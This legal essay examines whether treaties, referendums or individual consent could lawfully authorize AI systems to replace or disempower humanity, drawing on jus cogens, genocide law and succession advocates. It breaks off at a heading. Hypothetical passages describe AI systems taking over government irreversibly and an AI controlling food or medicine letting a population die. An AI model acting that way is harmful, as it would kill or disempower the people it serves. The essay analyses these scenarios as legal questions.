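# Peremptory norms and whether consent could authorize humanity's replacement

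## Peremptory norms, genocide and proposals to replace humanity

A peremptory norm, in Latin *jus cogens* ("compelling law"), is a rule of international law that states may not set aside by agreement. The prohibition of genocide is the usual example. Two governments can agree to disregard most of the rules that govern their dealings with each other, but a treaty to destroy a people is void even if both signed it freely.

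Some researchers and philosophers expect or hope that AI systems will one day replace humanity. Replacement here means a deliberate course after which AI systems control the future and humans either no longer exist or no longer govern themselves. No court has considered whether this could be made lawful by the agreement of the world's governments, an electorate, the people who would die, or every person alive, and hardly any legal writer has treated the question as a whole. The answer is partly settled law and partly positions that particular scholars defend. Much of it is inference, because the states that drafted the rules on genocide and extermination were thinking of some people destroying others.

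### How states make international law

International law has no legislature. States make most of it through treaties and custom. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it. Custom is a general practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it. It binds every state, including those that never took part in the practice, with a debated exception for a state that persistently objected while the rule was forming. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between states, applies both, along with general principles that national legal systems share.

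Because the rules come from what states do and accept, states can usually release one another from them. For instance, custom forbids a host government from opening a foreign embassy's diplomatic bag, but two governments could agree that each may X-ray the other's. Lawyers call this a derogation. Particular parties set a rule aside between themselves, or on one occasion, while it stays in force for everybody else.

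Derogation is easy to confuse with exception and modification. An exception is a case that the rule itself permits. For example, a state that fights off an invasion does not violate the prohibition on force, because the United Nations Charter preserves the right of self-defence. A modification changes the rule for everyone. Much of the dispute about consent is over whether it is a derogation, an exception or a modification.

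### What makes a norm peremptory

Article 53 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives the standard definition of a peremptory norm. It is a norm that "the international community of States as a whole" accepts and recognizes as one "from which no derogation is permitted". In principle, states can still modify such a norm, but only by a later norm of general international law "having the same character".

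In 2022 the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts whom the UN General Assembly elects to codify international law, completed a restatement of the subject. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022) repeat the Vienna definition in conclusion 3. Conclusion 2 describes the nature of such norms: they "reflect and protect fundamental values of the international community", they apply universally, and they rank above other rules of international law. An annex gives a list, expressly incomplete, of eight norms to which the Commission had previously attributed this status:

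- the prohibition of aggression
- the prohibition of genocide
- the prohibition of crimes against humanity
- the basic rules of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict)
- the prohibition of racial discrimination and apartheid
- the prohibition of slavery
- the prohibition of torture
- the right of self-determination

The prohibitions of genocide and crimes against humanity are the obvious candidates for norms that would forbid replacing humanity. Self-determination, the right of a people to decide its own political status, becomes important if humans survive but lose their power.

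The conclusions are not a treaty and are not binding by themselves. The International Law Commission recommended that the General Assembly take note of them and commend them to states, but the Assembly could not agree when it first considered the matter and postponed it. This weakens the annex more than it weakens the definition. In *Immunity, Derogation and the ILC*, the legal scholar Alexander Orakhelashvili calls most of the conclusions obvious restatements of earlier codifications, including the Vienna Convention. The ban on derogation has been treaty law for decades, so it does not depend on the Assembly's decision.

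### Genocide and extermination

Genocide has a narrower meaning in law than in ordinary speech. Under Article II of the Genocide Convention of 1948, a person commits it by doing any of five things with intent to destroy, in whole or in part, "a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, as such":

- killing members of the group
- causing serious bodily or mental harm to members of the group
- deliberately inflicting on the group living conditions calculated to destroy it physically, in whole or in part
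- imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group
- forcibly transferring children of the group to another group

The words "as such" mean that the perpetrator must aim at the group itself, choosing victims because they belong to it. The Convention covers private individuals, including company directors, as well as rulers and officials. States have separate duties not to commit genocide, to prevent it and to punish it.

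The legal meaning of genocidal "intent to destroy" affects any plan for succession by AI. The prevailing view is that "destroy" means physical or biological destruction, so wiping out a group's culture or institutions while its members live on is not genocide. That view has critics, but both sides accepted it in the most recent genocide case before the International Court of Justice, as Deen-Racsmány (2026) notes in *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal “Intent to Destroy”*.

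Someone who killed a people to make room for better minds might also argue that their only aim was to create those minds. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, explains that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, but need not be the only intent. In the case Klamberg discusses, proof that a government aimed at forced displacement or collective punishment would not by itself have ruled out genocide. It seems to follow that a benevolent aim would not rule it out either, if the planners meant to destroy the group to achieve that aim.

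Extermination belongs to a different category, crimes against humanity. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, defines these as acts such as murder, enslavement and torture when someone knowingly commits them as part of a "widespread or systematic attack directed against any civilian population". To prove extermination, prosecutors there must show that the accused killed at least one person as part of a mass killing of civilians. Starving people or cutting them off from medicine counts as killing when the conditions are calculated to destroy part of a population. An "attack" can be any course of conduct that involves repeated crimes of this kind and carries out the policy of a state or an organization, even if no soldiers take part.

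Scholars dispute whether humanity as a whole is a protected group under genocide law, since the Convention lists only national, ethnical, racial and religious groups. The crime of extermination can be committed against any civilian population, whether or not it is one of these groups.

### The International Court of Justice on genocide, 1951 to 2026

The Court was slow to call the prohibition of genocide "peremptory". In November 1950 the General Assembly asked it whether a state could join the Genocide Convention while rejecting some of its terms. In its advisory opinion of May 1951, eighteen years before the Vienna definition, the Court described genocide as "a denial of the right of existence of entire human groups", a phrase it took from an Assembly resolution of 1946. It also said that the principles underlying the Convention bind states even without any treaty obligation. This addresses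 who is bound but leaves open whether states could agree to make an exception.

The 1951 phrase "entire human groups" gives little support for extending genocide law to cover the end of the species, although it could be read to include humanity as a whole. The judges were explaining why the Convention mattered, and they did not change the list of protected groups in Article II.

The International Court of Justice first called the prohibition of genocide peremptory in 2006, in a case that the Democratic Republic of the Congo brought against Rwanda. It said the prohibition "assuredly" had this character but declined to hear the case because Rwanda had never accepted its jurisdiction over such disputes. The judges held that a norm's peremptory status does not give the Court jurisdiction without the parties' consent. A state could therefore prevent the Court from hearing a genocide claim by refusing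 consent, but its refusal could not make genocide lawful.

In 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia, the Court reaffirmed that the prohibition of genocide is a peremptory norm. It also held that states must not themselves commit genocide. The Convention does not expressly include this duty, and its first article covers only preventing and punishing genocide. In 2015, in the case between Croatia and Serbia, the Court again called the norm peremptory, and it rejected both states' claims because neither had proved intent to destroy a protected group.

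Until last month, the Court had affirmed three times that the prohibition of genocide is a peremptory norm but had never found that a state had committed genocide. On 19 November 2026, in its merits judgment in the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), it found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during a military campaign in 2017. The Court put the number of Rohingya killed at about 10,000, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). Its rulings are final and binding, but its only means of enforcing them is to report non-compliance to the Security Council.

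The judgment departs from earlier ones more in its result than in its statement of the law. Marko Milanovic finds in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that much of what the judges wrote about the definition of genocide restates orthodox positions. The judgments of 2006, 2007 and 2015 remain the ones to cite for the norm's peremptory status.

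The Court confirmed, in a clarification that Milanovic singles out, that killing members of a group can be an act of genocide even where the law of armed conflict permits the killing. Compliance with that law may be evidence about what the killers intended, but it does not take the deaths outside the definition. This bears on consent because, by analogy, a national statute that allowed people to be killed with their agreement would not take the deaths outside the definition either. The analogy is an inference, and the judges had no reason to consider such a statute.

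The case also shows that a state can sue without being injured itself. The Gambia, in West Africa, had suffered no injury from Myanmar's campaign. It could sue because the duties in the Convention are *erga omnes partes*, meaning that each party owes them to all the others and any of them may object to a breach. (An obligation *erga omnes* is one that a state owes to the international community as a whole.) EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), by Jane Alice Hofbauer and Philipp Janig, notes that the Court for the first time ordered reparation at the request of an uninjured state, in the interest of the victims. In 2001 the Commission had described such a claim as partly a development of the law, and states had hardly ever tried one. If uninjured states can now obtain reparation for victims, a government that wanted to destroy a people could not protect itself merely by buying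 off the victims' neighbours.

### Who wants succession, and who has to agree

The idea that machines will inherit the world from humans is older than the computer, but its modern form comes mostly from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec calmly foresaw a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". *Robot* (1999) advised giving these descendants every advantage and said humans should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Moravec modelled this succession on children outliving their parents, which does not require the parents' formal consent, and the scheme includes no act of consent.

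The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that if we could create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, we should "engineer our extinction" to free the planet's resources for them. In his argument, a far better world for those who come later outweighs a comparatively small loss to those alive now. The consent of those alive now is not one of his premises, though obtaining it could help keep the loss small.

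Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the method of training AI by reward), argued in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that people should prepare for the handover and not fear it. He comes closer than Moravec or Shiller to asking for consent. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, but did not specify whose agreement would count or how to obtain it. In the same interview, his argument that succession is inevitable starts from the premise that humanity has no common government or common view, which would also mean that nobody could consent on humanity's behalf.

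Daniel Faggella, a writer who runs an AI research firm, argues that the aim of building advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly prefer it to humanity as the ruler of the future. This is a test of the successor's quality, although it sounds like a test of consent. A person can judge that a machine would rule better without authorizing it to rule.

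On the other side, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences. Such a machine would have no claim of its own to the future, although the objective by itself would allow machines to succeed humanity if people came to prefer it. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, calls for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms humans. Its signatories fear disempowerment and possible extinction, among other harms. The ban would last until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely.

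The opponents make the clearest demand for consent, and it concerns building the technology. Public support for building superintelligence that stays under human control would not be agreement to die out or to be ruled by it. Neither camp has worked out a procedure by which humanity could agree to its own replacement, and none of these works discusses peremptory norms.

### Four cases

"Replacement" covers events that the law treats very differently, so an answer that is right for one can be badly wrong for another. This section distinguishes four cases.

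If an organized programme killed all living humans, or withheld what they need to survive, and AI systems carried on alone, the conduct would match the acts in the definitions of both genocide and extermination.

*Compulsory sterilization.* The authorities sterilize the whole population without its consent but kill nobody, and humanity ends about a century later when its last members die. Extermination requires killing, so it does not apply. The closest provisions are the genocidal act of imposing measures to prevent births and the separate crime against humanity of enforced sterilization. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, the Court examined the births provision at length in relation to the restrictions Myanmar had placed on Rohingya marriages and births.

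*Voluntary childlessness.* Every adult freely decides to have no children, perhaps because they find humanity's successors worthy. Humanity dies out just as completely as it would after compulsory sterilization, and in about the same time.

*Transfer of power.* Humans survive, possibly in comfort, and continue to have families, but AI systems govern and people cannot take power back. This is not genocide under the prevailing reading of "destroy". If a peremptory norm forbids it, that norm is most likely the right of self-determination.

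### The argument that no consent could suffice

There is a short argument that would settle the matter for every kind of consent at once:

1. Replacing humanity is an act that a peremptory norm forbids.
2. Peremptory norms allow no derogation.
3. To authorize a forbidden act by consent is to derogate from the norm that forbids it.
4. Therefore no consent can authorize the replacement of humanity.

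The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premise 2 is settled law because it is half of the definition in Article 53. The difficulty is with premises 1 and 3, which must both be true of the same act. Taking a bicycle with the owner's permission is not theft, because theft is defined as taking without permission. Here consent removes an element of the wrong. In other crimes, consent could matter only as a defence that excuses conduct already meeting the full definition, and the law may not allow that defence for the gravest crimes. Premise 1 must therefore be true of a replacement to which people have consented. This is plausible for killing. For sterilization, it depends on whether "imposing" a measure can describe something that people asked for.

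A group of states that agreed to a replacement by treaty would have to deny premise 3 of the argument and maintain that their agreement falls within an exception, since otherwise the treaty would derogate from the norm and be void. All states acting together could instead accept all three premises and change the norm, so the conclusion would hold only as long as the present norm does.

The consent of the people who would die or be sterilized casts doubt on premise 1 wherever the definition of the crime includes force or unwillingness. It also casts doubt on premise 3, because states derogate from rules between states, and a person who agrees to an injury is not obviously doing the same thing. A democratic vote raises a further doubt about premise 3, because self-determination is itself on the Commission's list. An electorate might therefore say that it was exercising a peremptory right rather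 than derogating from any norm.

Children and people not yet born do not give their own consent, which makes it harder to claim that everybody agreed and so helps the argument's defenders. The cases of voluntary childlessness and a peaceful transfer of power again challenge premise 1. If nobody kills, sterilizes or coerces anyone, an opponent of replacement has to identify a norm that forbids it before relying on the ban on derogation.

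## What the consent of states can do

An agreement to replace humanity would most likely be a treaty, because governments already agree to many things on behalf of their populations. Under most rules of international law, an act wrongs nobody if every state that could insist on the rule has agreed to the act. Peremptory norms limit this principle.

### How consent makes an act lawful

The principle appears in Article 20 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), a restatement of the rules on when a state is responsible for breaking international law. If one state validly consents to a particular act by another, the act does not wrong the consenting state as long as it stays within the limits of the consent. States rely on this every day when they let each other's aircraft cross their airspace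 or allow foreign officials to make inquiries on their territory.

Such consent suspends the duty only for the agreed occasion. Permission for commercial flights over a country does not cover aircraft carrying troops, and foreign soldiers may not stay beyond the agreed period. A state must also consent before the act or while it is under way. If it accepts the act only later, it may lose its right to complain, but lawyers treat that as a waiver rather than consent.

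Consent must come from someone with the authority to give it, and who has that authority depends on the act. Only the head of a diplomatic mission can let the host state's officials into the mission's premises, but agreeing to a foreign military base is a much larger matter. When Belgium sent troops to the Congo in 1960, it was unclear whether a regional authority could consent to their arrival or only the central government. It is hard to think of any official with the authority to agree to the death of the whole population. The commentary allows for this, noting that in some cases the question is whether the state could validly consent at all.

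Coercion, fraud, corruption and error can all invalidate consent. The best-known example is Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938. The Nuremberg tribunal, which tried leading Nazis after the war, found that Austria had not consented. It added that any consent would have been the product of coercion and would not have excused the annexation. Error could matter more in an agreement about AI. Suppose a government agreed to humanity's replacement because its advisers wrongly assured it that the new systems were conscious. It could argue that its consent had never been valid.

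A state must actually express its consent. Other states may not presume it on the ground that the state would have agreed if asked. Conduct can be enough, however. In 1911 an arbitral tribunal held that France had implicitly consented to the British authorities' arrest of a man named Savarkar, because a French gendarme had helped them. By this standard, it would not be enough to argue that every government would welcome succession if it understood how good the successors would be, because that would be presuming consent that no government has expressed.

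Finally, a state can release others only from what they owe to it. When Germany and Austria planned a customs union in 1931, Germany owed all the parties to the Treaty of Versailles a duty to respect Austria's independence, so Austria's agreement would not have released Germany from its duty to the rest. The same reasoning applies with more force to genocide, because every state has a legal interest in preventing it. If a government allowed a neighbour to exterminate the government's own people, every other state would keep its claim. But this reasoning would not defeat an agreement among all states, because no state's consent would be missing, so only the special status of peremptory norms can defeat such an agreement.

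### Why consent is no excuse for breaching a peremptory norm

Consent is one of six circumstances that can justify or excuse an act that would otherwise breach a state's duties. The others are self-defence, countermeasures (breaking a duty in order to make another state comply with its own), force majeure, distress and necessity. Article 26 excludes all six where the act breaches a peremptory norm. Conclusion 18 in the International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022) restates the exclusion.

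The Commission gives the example that a genocide cannot justify a counter-genocide, although countermeasures are often a lawful response to a breach. The International Court of Justice likewise said in 1997, in the case between Bosnia and Yugoslavia, that one breach of the Genocide Convention could never excuse another.

Someone who favoured replacement might instead plead necessity, arguing that the act was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. For example, a government might claim that only a handover to machines could prevent a worse catastrophe. Article 26 rules out that plea, whatever the facts, if the handover involves genocide or extermination. According to the 2022 commentary, an investment tribunal relied on Article 26 in 2015 to stop Zimbabwe from pleading necessity for racial discrimination, although the tribunal did not itself decide that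 the prohibition of such discrimination was peremptory.

However, Article 26 only removes excuses for breaching a peremptory norm. According to the 2001 commentary, it does not settle whether there has been a breach. The commentary adds that one state cannot release another from the prohibition of genocide or torture, "whether by treaty or otherwise", but that a state's consent may be relevant in applying some other peremptory norms. Its example is a state that accepts a foreign military presence on its territory for a lawful purpose. The prohibition on using force is therefore the natural candidate for a peremptory norm that leaves room for consent.

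### Armed force and the invited army

States and scholars widely regard the prohibition on using force against another state as peremptory. Yet a government may invite foreign troops to fight on its territory, and a valid invitation makes their presence and use of force lawful. Because states cannot derogate from a peremptory norm, it seems that either the prohibition is not peremptory or consenting to force is not a derogation.

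Green's *Questioning the Peremptory Status of the Prohibition of the Use of Force* (2011) questions whether the prohibition is peremptory, but acknowledges that an overwhelming majority of scholars accept that it is. Those scholars have to explain why a state can invite another to use force on its territory.

Helmersen's *The Prohibition of the Use of Force as Jus Cogens* (2014) distinguishes derogations and exceptions from a rule's scope, which is the range of conduct the rule covers. On this account, the prohibition does not cover force to which the territorial state has consented, so there is nothing to derogate from. Self-defence is an exception in customary law. Force authorized by the UN Security Council is harder to explain, because the Council's authority comes from a treaty, the UN Charter, and a treaty cannot override a peremptory norm. Helmersen considers several explanations,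 including that only the prohibition of aggression is peremptory and that the Charter ranks above peremptory norms.

Lawyers use "derogation" in two senses. Johnston (2018), in *Derogation and the scope of the jus cogens norm*, describes a narrow view, on which states derogate from a rule only when they contract out of it among themselves. On the broad view, which Johnston defends, any rule that makes conduct contrary to the norm lawful is a derogation. On this view, a peremptory norm can have no true exceptions, and any apparent exception must be a limit on the norm's scope. Helmersen and Johnston would therefore describe self-defence differently, but they agree that a state acting in self-defence does not violate the peremptory norm.

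Derogating from a rule is also different from breaking it. A state that invades its neighbour without claiming a legal basis has breached the prohibition of aggression. It would be attempting to derogate if it relied on another rule or agreement to justify the invasion legally. So a treaty authorizing a massacre and the massacre itself raise separate legal questions.

Johnston (2021) turns the broad view into a method for finding where a peremptory norm ends. One begins with the general prohibition in customary law and removes everything that states accept as lawful. For force, this leaves a ban on force that the territorial state has not consented to, that is not lawful self-defence and that nobody has validly authorized under the Charter. Whether consent takes an act outside the general prohibition or excuses a breach of it, the peremptory part of the rule does not cover the act. A customary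 rule can have a peremptory core and an outer part from which states may derogate.

One objection is that this makes peremptory status rather empty. If lawyers can treat every accepted derogation as a limit on scope, the norm forbids only what states already refuse to allow. Johnston accepts this, but replies that peremptory status matters when someone wants to change the norm. Once a norm is peremptory, a group of states cannot add a new derogation unless a very large majority of states accepts the change. By the same reasoning, a dozen governments that favoured AI succession could not permit it for themselves by signing a treaty and calling the new permission a limit on the scope of the prohibition.

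A state's consent to foreign armed force has limits. In December 1979, days after Soviet troops moved into Afghanistan, the US State Department's legal adviser considered whether a Soviet-Afghan treaty could justify the intervention. He concluded, in a memorandum quoted in the 2022 commentary, that if the treaty did support such an intervention, it would be void for conflict with a peremptory norm. A government's consent to the arrival of troops is also not consent to everything they might do. If a state invited a foreign army to help exterminate its citizens, the invitation could not make the killings lawful, and the army's presence would lack the lawful purpose that the Commission's example requires.

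### Whether genocide leaves a similar opening

Johnston's method gives a different result for genocide. States have not accepted any rule that lets one government destroy a people with another's permission, so the general prohibition has no such exception. Johnston says there may be doubt about whether borderline conduct counts as genocide or torture, but the prohibition is absolute for any conduct that meets the definition.

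The lack of any accepted permission is weak evidence by itself. As Johnston points out, states may have created no exception only because they never wanted one, and no government has yet had a reason to seek one for succession by AI. There is better evidence on genocide, including judgments that the prohibition is peremptory and the Commission's statement that states cannot release one another from it by treaty.

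The difference between force and genocide seems to lie in whom each prohibition protects, although this is an inference. The prohibition on force protects a state's territory and independence, so a state that invites foreign troops in is dealing with its own protection. The prohibition of genocide protects groups of people, so a government that agrees to their destruction is disposing of a protection that belongs to them.

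A wartime example supports this reading. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg, trying members of the Krupp arms company, considered a supposed agreement between Germany and the Vichy government of France to use French prisoners of war in German arms production. As Johnston recounts, the tribunal found too little evidence that the agreement existed, but said that it would have been void in any case as manifestly contrary to good morals. The tribunal did not think that a government could sign away the protection of its own captured soldiers, though its remark did not decide the case and concerned forced labour rather than genocide.

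The consent of states cannot authorize compulsory sterilization either. The measure is still imposed on the people sterilized, even if their government agreed to it with other governments. If the word "imposing" in the Genocide Convention leaves room for consent, only those sterilized could give it, whereas people who choose not to have children need no state's permission.

The consent of states could have the most legal effect in a transfer of power that leaves humans alive. States can limit their own powers by treaty, and the law on genocide does not prevent this. But the right of self-determination belongs to peoples, so a government might again be giving away something it does not own.

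### A treaty signed by every member of the United Nations

Suppose that all 193 members of the United Nations sign a treaty authorizing an organized programme to kill every living person, after which AI systems carry on alone. Every signature is valid, since the ministers had authority to sign and nobody threatened or deceived them. The treaty authorizes only this programme and leaves the prohibitions of genocide and extermination in place. Whether all states together could change those prohibitions is a separate question.

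Under conclusion 10, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when the parties conclude it. This treaty would never have legal force because, even if humanity as a whole is not a protected group under the Genocide Convention, it would conflict with the peremptory prohibition of crimes against humanity, which covers extermination. A prosecutor could even use the treaty as written proof that the killing carried out a state policy.

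Conclusion 11 makes the whole treaty void. Even if other clauses promised painless deaths, preserved the world's libraries and required the AI systems to look after animals, the parties could not strike out the authorization to kill and keep the rest. If a treaty was lawful when it was made but conflicts with a norm that emerged later, its harmless provisions can survive, but only if the parties can apply them separately from the rest, the offending provisions were not essential to the parties' consent, and continuing would not be unjust. This exception would not help the signatories, because the prohibition of genocide already exists.

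Conclusion 12 requires the parties to eliminate, as far as possible, the consequences of acts that relied on provisions conflicting with the norm, and to bring their relations into line with it. The 2022 commentary explains that this is a duty to make best efforts, since some consequences cannot be reversed. It applies only to acts under the conflicting provisions, so the signatories would not have to demolish an archive built under the clause on libraries. If they completed the programme, nobody would be left to perform the duty. If they abandoned it halfway, they would presumably have to dismantle the means of killing and free anyone they were holding, although they could not reverse the deaths.

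These steps are the most secure part of the example, because conclusions 10 to 12 closely follow the Vienna Convention. These rules have seldom been used. One scholar quoted by the Commission wonders whether the Convention's provisions are "virtually a dead letter", and governments rarely write plainly unlawful aims into treaties.

The nearest judicial example concerns slavery. In 1993, in a dispute about reparation, one side relied on an old agreement between the Netherlands and the Saramaka, a community in Suriname. The Saramaka had promised in it to capture escaped slaves and return them to slavery. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that if the agreement were a treaty, it would be null and void because it conflicted with peremptory norms. The slavery provisions were enough to deprive the whole agreement of legal effect, even though the dispute was not about them.

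Signing the treaty would not by itself violate the ban on derogation. Johnston argues that "no derogation is permitted" means that no derogation is possible. On this reading, states that attempt one fail to change their duties, and they are responsible only if they then act on the attempt. But the Genocide Convention separately covers conspiracy, incitement, attempt and complicity, so ministers who agreed to destroy a protected group could be liable before anyone died.

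### Reservations, declarations and Security Council resolutions

The signatories might instead try a reservation, a statement that a state can sometimes attach when joining a treaty to exclude or change the effect of a provision for that state. Suppose a state accepted the Genocide Convention "except where a worthier form of intelligence will succeed the group". Under conclusion 13, the peremptory norm would still fully bind that state, even if the reservation were valid. The reservation would almost certainly be invalid, because it would defeat the object and purpose of the Convention.

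A government could also solemnly declare, without any treaty, that it would hand over its population for the programme. States can sometimes bind themselves by such declarations, but under conclusion 15 this one would create no obligation. The government could therefore change its mind without wronging anyone who had relied on it.

A UN Security Council resolution is a more serious possibility. Council decisions bind all UN members, and when the Council acts under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace, it does not need the consent of the states affected. Article 103 gives members' Charter obligations priority over their obligations under other agreements. Under Conclusion 16, however, a resolution is not binding to the extent that it conflicts with a peremptory norm. The International Law Commission reasons that the conflicting part creates no obligation, so there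 is nothing for Article 103 to give priority to. The rest of the resolution can remain in force if it is separable, whereas a treaty that conflicts with an existing peremptory norm is entirely void.

Some powerful states resisted this conclusion. Britain said that no state practice supports refusing to comply with a binding resolution because of an alleged breach of a peremptory norm. Russia said that the discussion had no basis in practice and that others could misread the conclusion in a way that undermined the Council. The Nordic countries, by contrast, had called it a widely held view that peremptory norms limit the Council's powers. The objectors worried that states might use peremptory norms as a pretext for disobedience. None of the objections the Commission reports amounts to a claim that the Council could order genocide. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that a resolution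 would openly conflict with a peremptory norm, and it told states to look first for an interpretation that avoids the conflict.

A conflict could also arise indirectly. In 1991 the Security Council banned arms deliveries to the whole of Yugoslavia, which was then breaking up. In 1993 Bosnia, by then independent and at war, asked the International Court of Justice to say that it must have the means to prevent genocide against its people. The *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Lauterpacht* (1993) points out that the embargo affected the two sides unequally, because the Bosnian Serbs could draw on Serbia's arms factories and the Yugoslav army's stocks and the Bosnian Muslims could not. Lauterpacht saw a direct link between the embargo and the exposure of the Muslim population to genocidal acts.

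Lauterpacht thought the Council was subject to some legal controls, and that the Court must insist that UN organs follow the rules governing their work. But he held that the Court could not substitute its judgment for the Council's on whether there was a threat to peace or what political steps to take. The 2001 commentary cites his remarks as a possible analogy for an obligation that looks innocent when states accept it and only later conflicts with a peremptory norm. The opinion was his own, and the Court's order did not address the issue.

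This kind of conflict seems more plausible than a resolution openly ordering human extinction. For example, the Council might require all states to give an AI system control of food supplies or medicine during an emergency, and the system might then begin to let a population die. By analogy with conclusion 16, the resolution would stop binding states to the extent that compliance meant taking part in the killing.

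### Who could object if every state had signed

Under conclusion 17, any state may hold another responsible for breaching a peremptory norm, even if the breach did not injure it. The Gambia's case against Myanmar rested on a similar right under the Genocide Convention. An uninjured state can demand that the wrongdoer stop the breach, guarantee not to repeat it, and make reparation to the victims.

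In the example, however, every UN member is a participant. A few outsiders might object, such as the Holy See, a non-member observer at the UN. Otherwise the complaint would have to come from a signatory that had changed its mind, perhaps after an election. Its signature should not prevent it from complaining, because a void treaty gives the other parties no right to its cooperation. They might reply that a state that had helped plan the killing could not complain about it, an argument known as the "clean hands" doctrine. International courts have rarely applied this doctrine, according to the 2001 commentary.

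The dissenting state would also face an awkward procedure under Conclusion 21, which recommends that a state give the others written notice before acting on a treaty's invalidity, and then wait at least three months unless the matter is especially urgent. If another state objects, they should try to settle the dispute peacefully. If they have not settled it after twelve months and the objecting state offers to go to the International Court of Justice, the first state should hold back until the dispute is resolved. These steps are meant to stop states from escaping inconvenient treaties merely by declaring them void. They cannot rightly be applied so mechanically that a state must keep taking part in mass killing while it waits for an answer, because the state would be violating the peremptory norm throughout. The procedure is only a recommendation, and it allows for urgency.

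All the signatories would have further duties under conclusion 19, which applies to gross or systematic breaches. States must cooperate by lawful means to end such a breach, and must not recognize the resulting situation as lawful or help to maintain it. In 2001 the Commission doubted whether the duty to cooperate was already part of customary law, but by 2022 it considered the duty established. Refusing recognition can have practical effects. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council told states not to recognize the annexation, and Britain's highest court later refused to treat acts resulting from the invasion as legally valid.

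In the case of AI succession, the duty not to recognize would forbid states from treating the machines' control of a depopulated country as lawful. This could matter if the programme had destroyed some countries but not others. Once the killing was complete, no state would be left to refuse recognition, because the rules on serious breaches depend on part of the international community surviving the breach.

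A state willing to object might still find no court to hear it, because a norm's peremptory status does not by itself give a court jurisdiction. Rwanda had made a reservation to the article of the Genocide Convention that sends disputes to the International Court of Justice, and the Court gave effect to that reservation when the Congo brought a case against Rwanda. Conclusion 13 does not prevent this, because the reservation concerned only the Court's jurisdiction. Judge ad hoc Dugard, whom Johnston quotes, warned against using peremptory norms to overthrow accepted doctrines of international law.

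Survivors who sued a foreign government in a national court could face a similar obstacle, because states are generally immune from civil claims in one another's courts. In 2012, in a case between Germany and Italy, the International Court of Justice found no conflict between that immunity and peremptory norms, because a rule about where someone may sue does not make the underlying act lawful.

The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which does not depend on the consent of the states concerned. But a majority of the governments that had signed the treaty would have to vote for the request.

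## Whether states together could change the prohibition

The treaty in the last example was void because it purported to authorize an act that the prohibitions of genocide and extermination still forbade. The same governments could try to change the prohibitions first. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention allows a later norm of the same character to modify a peremptory norm. This is the best legal route for anyone who wants states to authorize humanity's replacement, because a state that acted under the changed norm would need no excuse.

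### How many states would have to agree

Under conclusion 7, a norm is peremptory if "a very large and representative majority of States" accepts it as such, so unanimity is not required. At the Vienna conference of 1968 and 1969, states added the words "international community of States as a whole" to a draft that had mentioned only the ban on derogation. The chair of the drafting committee explained that "as a whole" did not mean every state. States that want to modify a peremptory norm must reach this threshold again, because the new norm must also be peremptory.

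The International Law Commission did not specify how many states must accept a peremptory norm. It said that a simple majority is too small, that counting states is not enough, and that acceptance must extend across regions, legal systems and cultures. If every UN member outside Africa accepted a norm permitting humanity's replacement and every African member refused, 139 of 193 states, or 72 percent, would support it. The norm would probably still fail because no African state accepted it.

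One large state might also be able to block the change. *Change of Peremptory Norms of General International Law (Jus Cogens)* (Kleinlein, 2023) quotes a formula from the 1969 session in Vienna, "absence of dissent by any important element of the international community". By that test, China alone could probably prevent a modification, while a small state such as Tuvalu could not.

A persistent objector is normally exempt from a customary rule, but under conclusion 14 this exemption does not apply to peremptory norms. Objections matter more before the norm forms. According to the commentary, if several states object, a rule might still become custom but fail to become peremptory. A customary rule allowing replacement would then leave the prohibition in place, because an ordinary rule cannot displace a peremptory one.

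If the change did pass the threshold, a government that had always opposed it could no longer accuse the others of violating the old norm. But if states had changed only the prohibitions of genocide and crimes against humanity, invading an unwilling country to kill its people would still be aggression, which a separate peremptory norm forbids. A worldwide programme would therefore need either every state's agreement or a change to that norm too. This is an inference from the Commission's list, since no source considers such a case.

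### Whether a world referendum would count

Under the third paragraph of conclusion 7, the positions of actors other than states may provide context but cannot form part of the acceptance that a peremptory norm requires. Suppose the United Nations held a referendum in which 90 percent of the world's adults voted to let AI systems replace humanity. The vote would not make international law. Governments might feel obliged to respond, and what they then said and did, rather than the ballots, would count as evidence of acceptance. A petition from AI companies or a declaration by the AI systems would have no more effect than the vote.

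Canada suggested in 2016 that the Commission widen the test to include international and non-governmental organizations. The Commission had considered a similar change in 1982, dropping the words "of States" from the definition in a parallel set of rules, but kept them because, as the law stood, only states could establish peremptory norms. Alain Pellet, a former chairman of the Commission, writes in *Comments in Response to Christine Chinkin and in Defense of Jus Cogens* (2006) that acceptance by the international community in general, and not only by states, is probably now part of the definition. It is unclear whether he means that this wider community must agree as well as the states or could agree in their place.

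Conclusion 7 does not require governments to ask their populations before accepting a new norm, so in principle governments could change the prohibition of genocide even if most people opposed the change.

### Who would decide that the norm had changed

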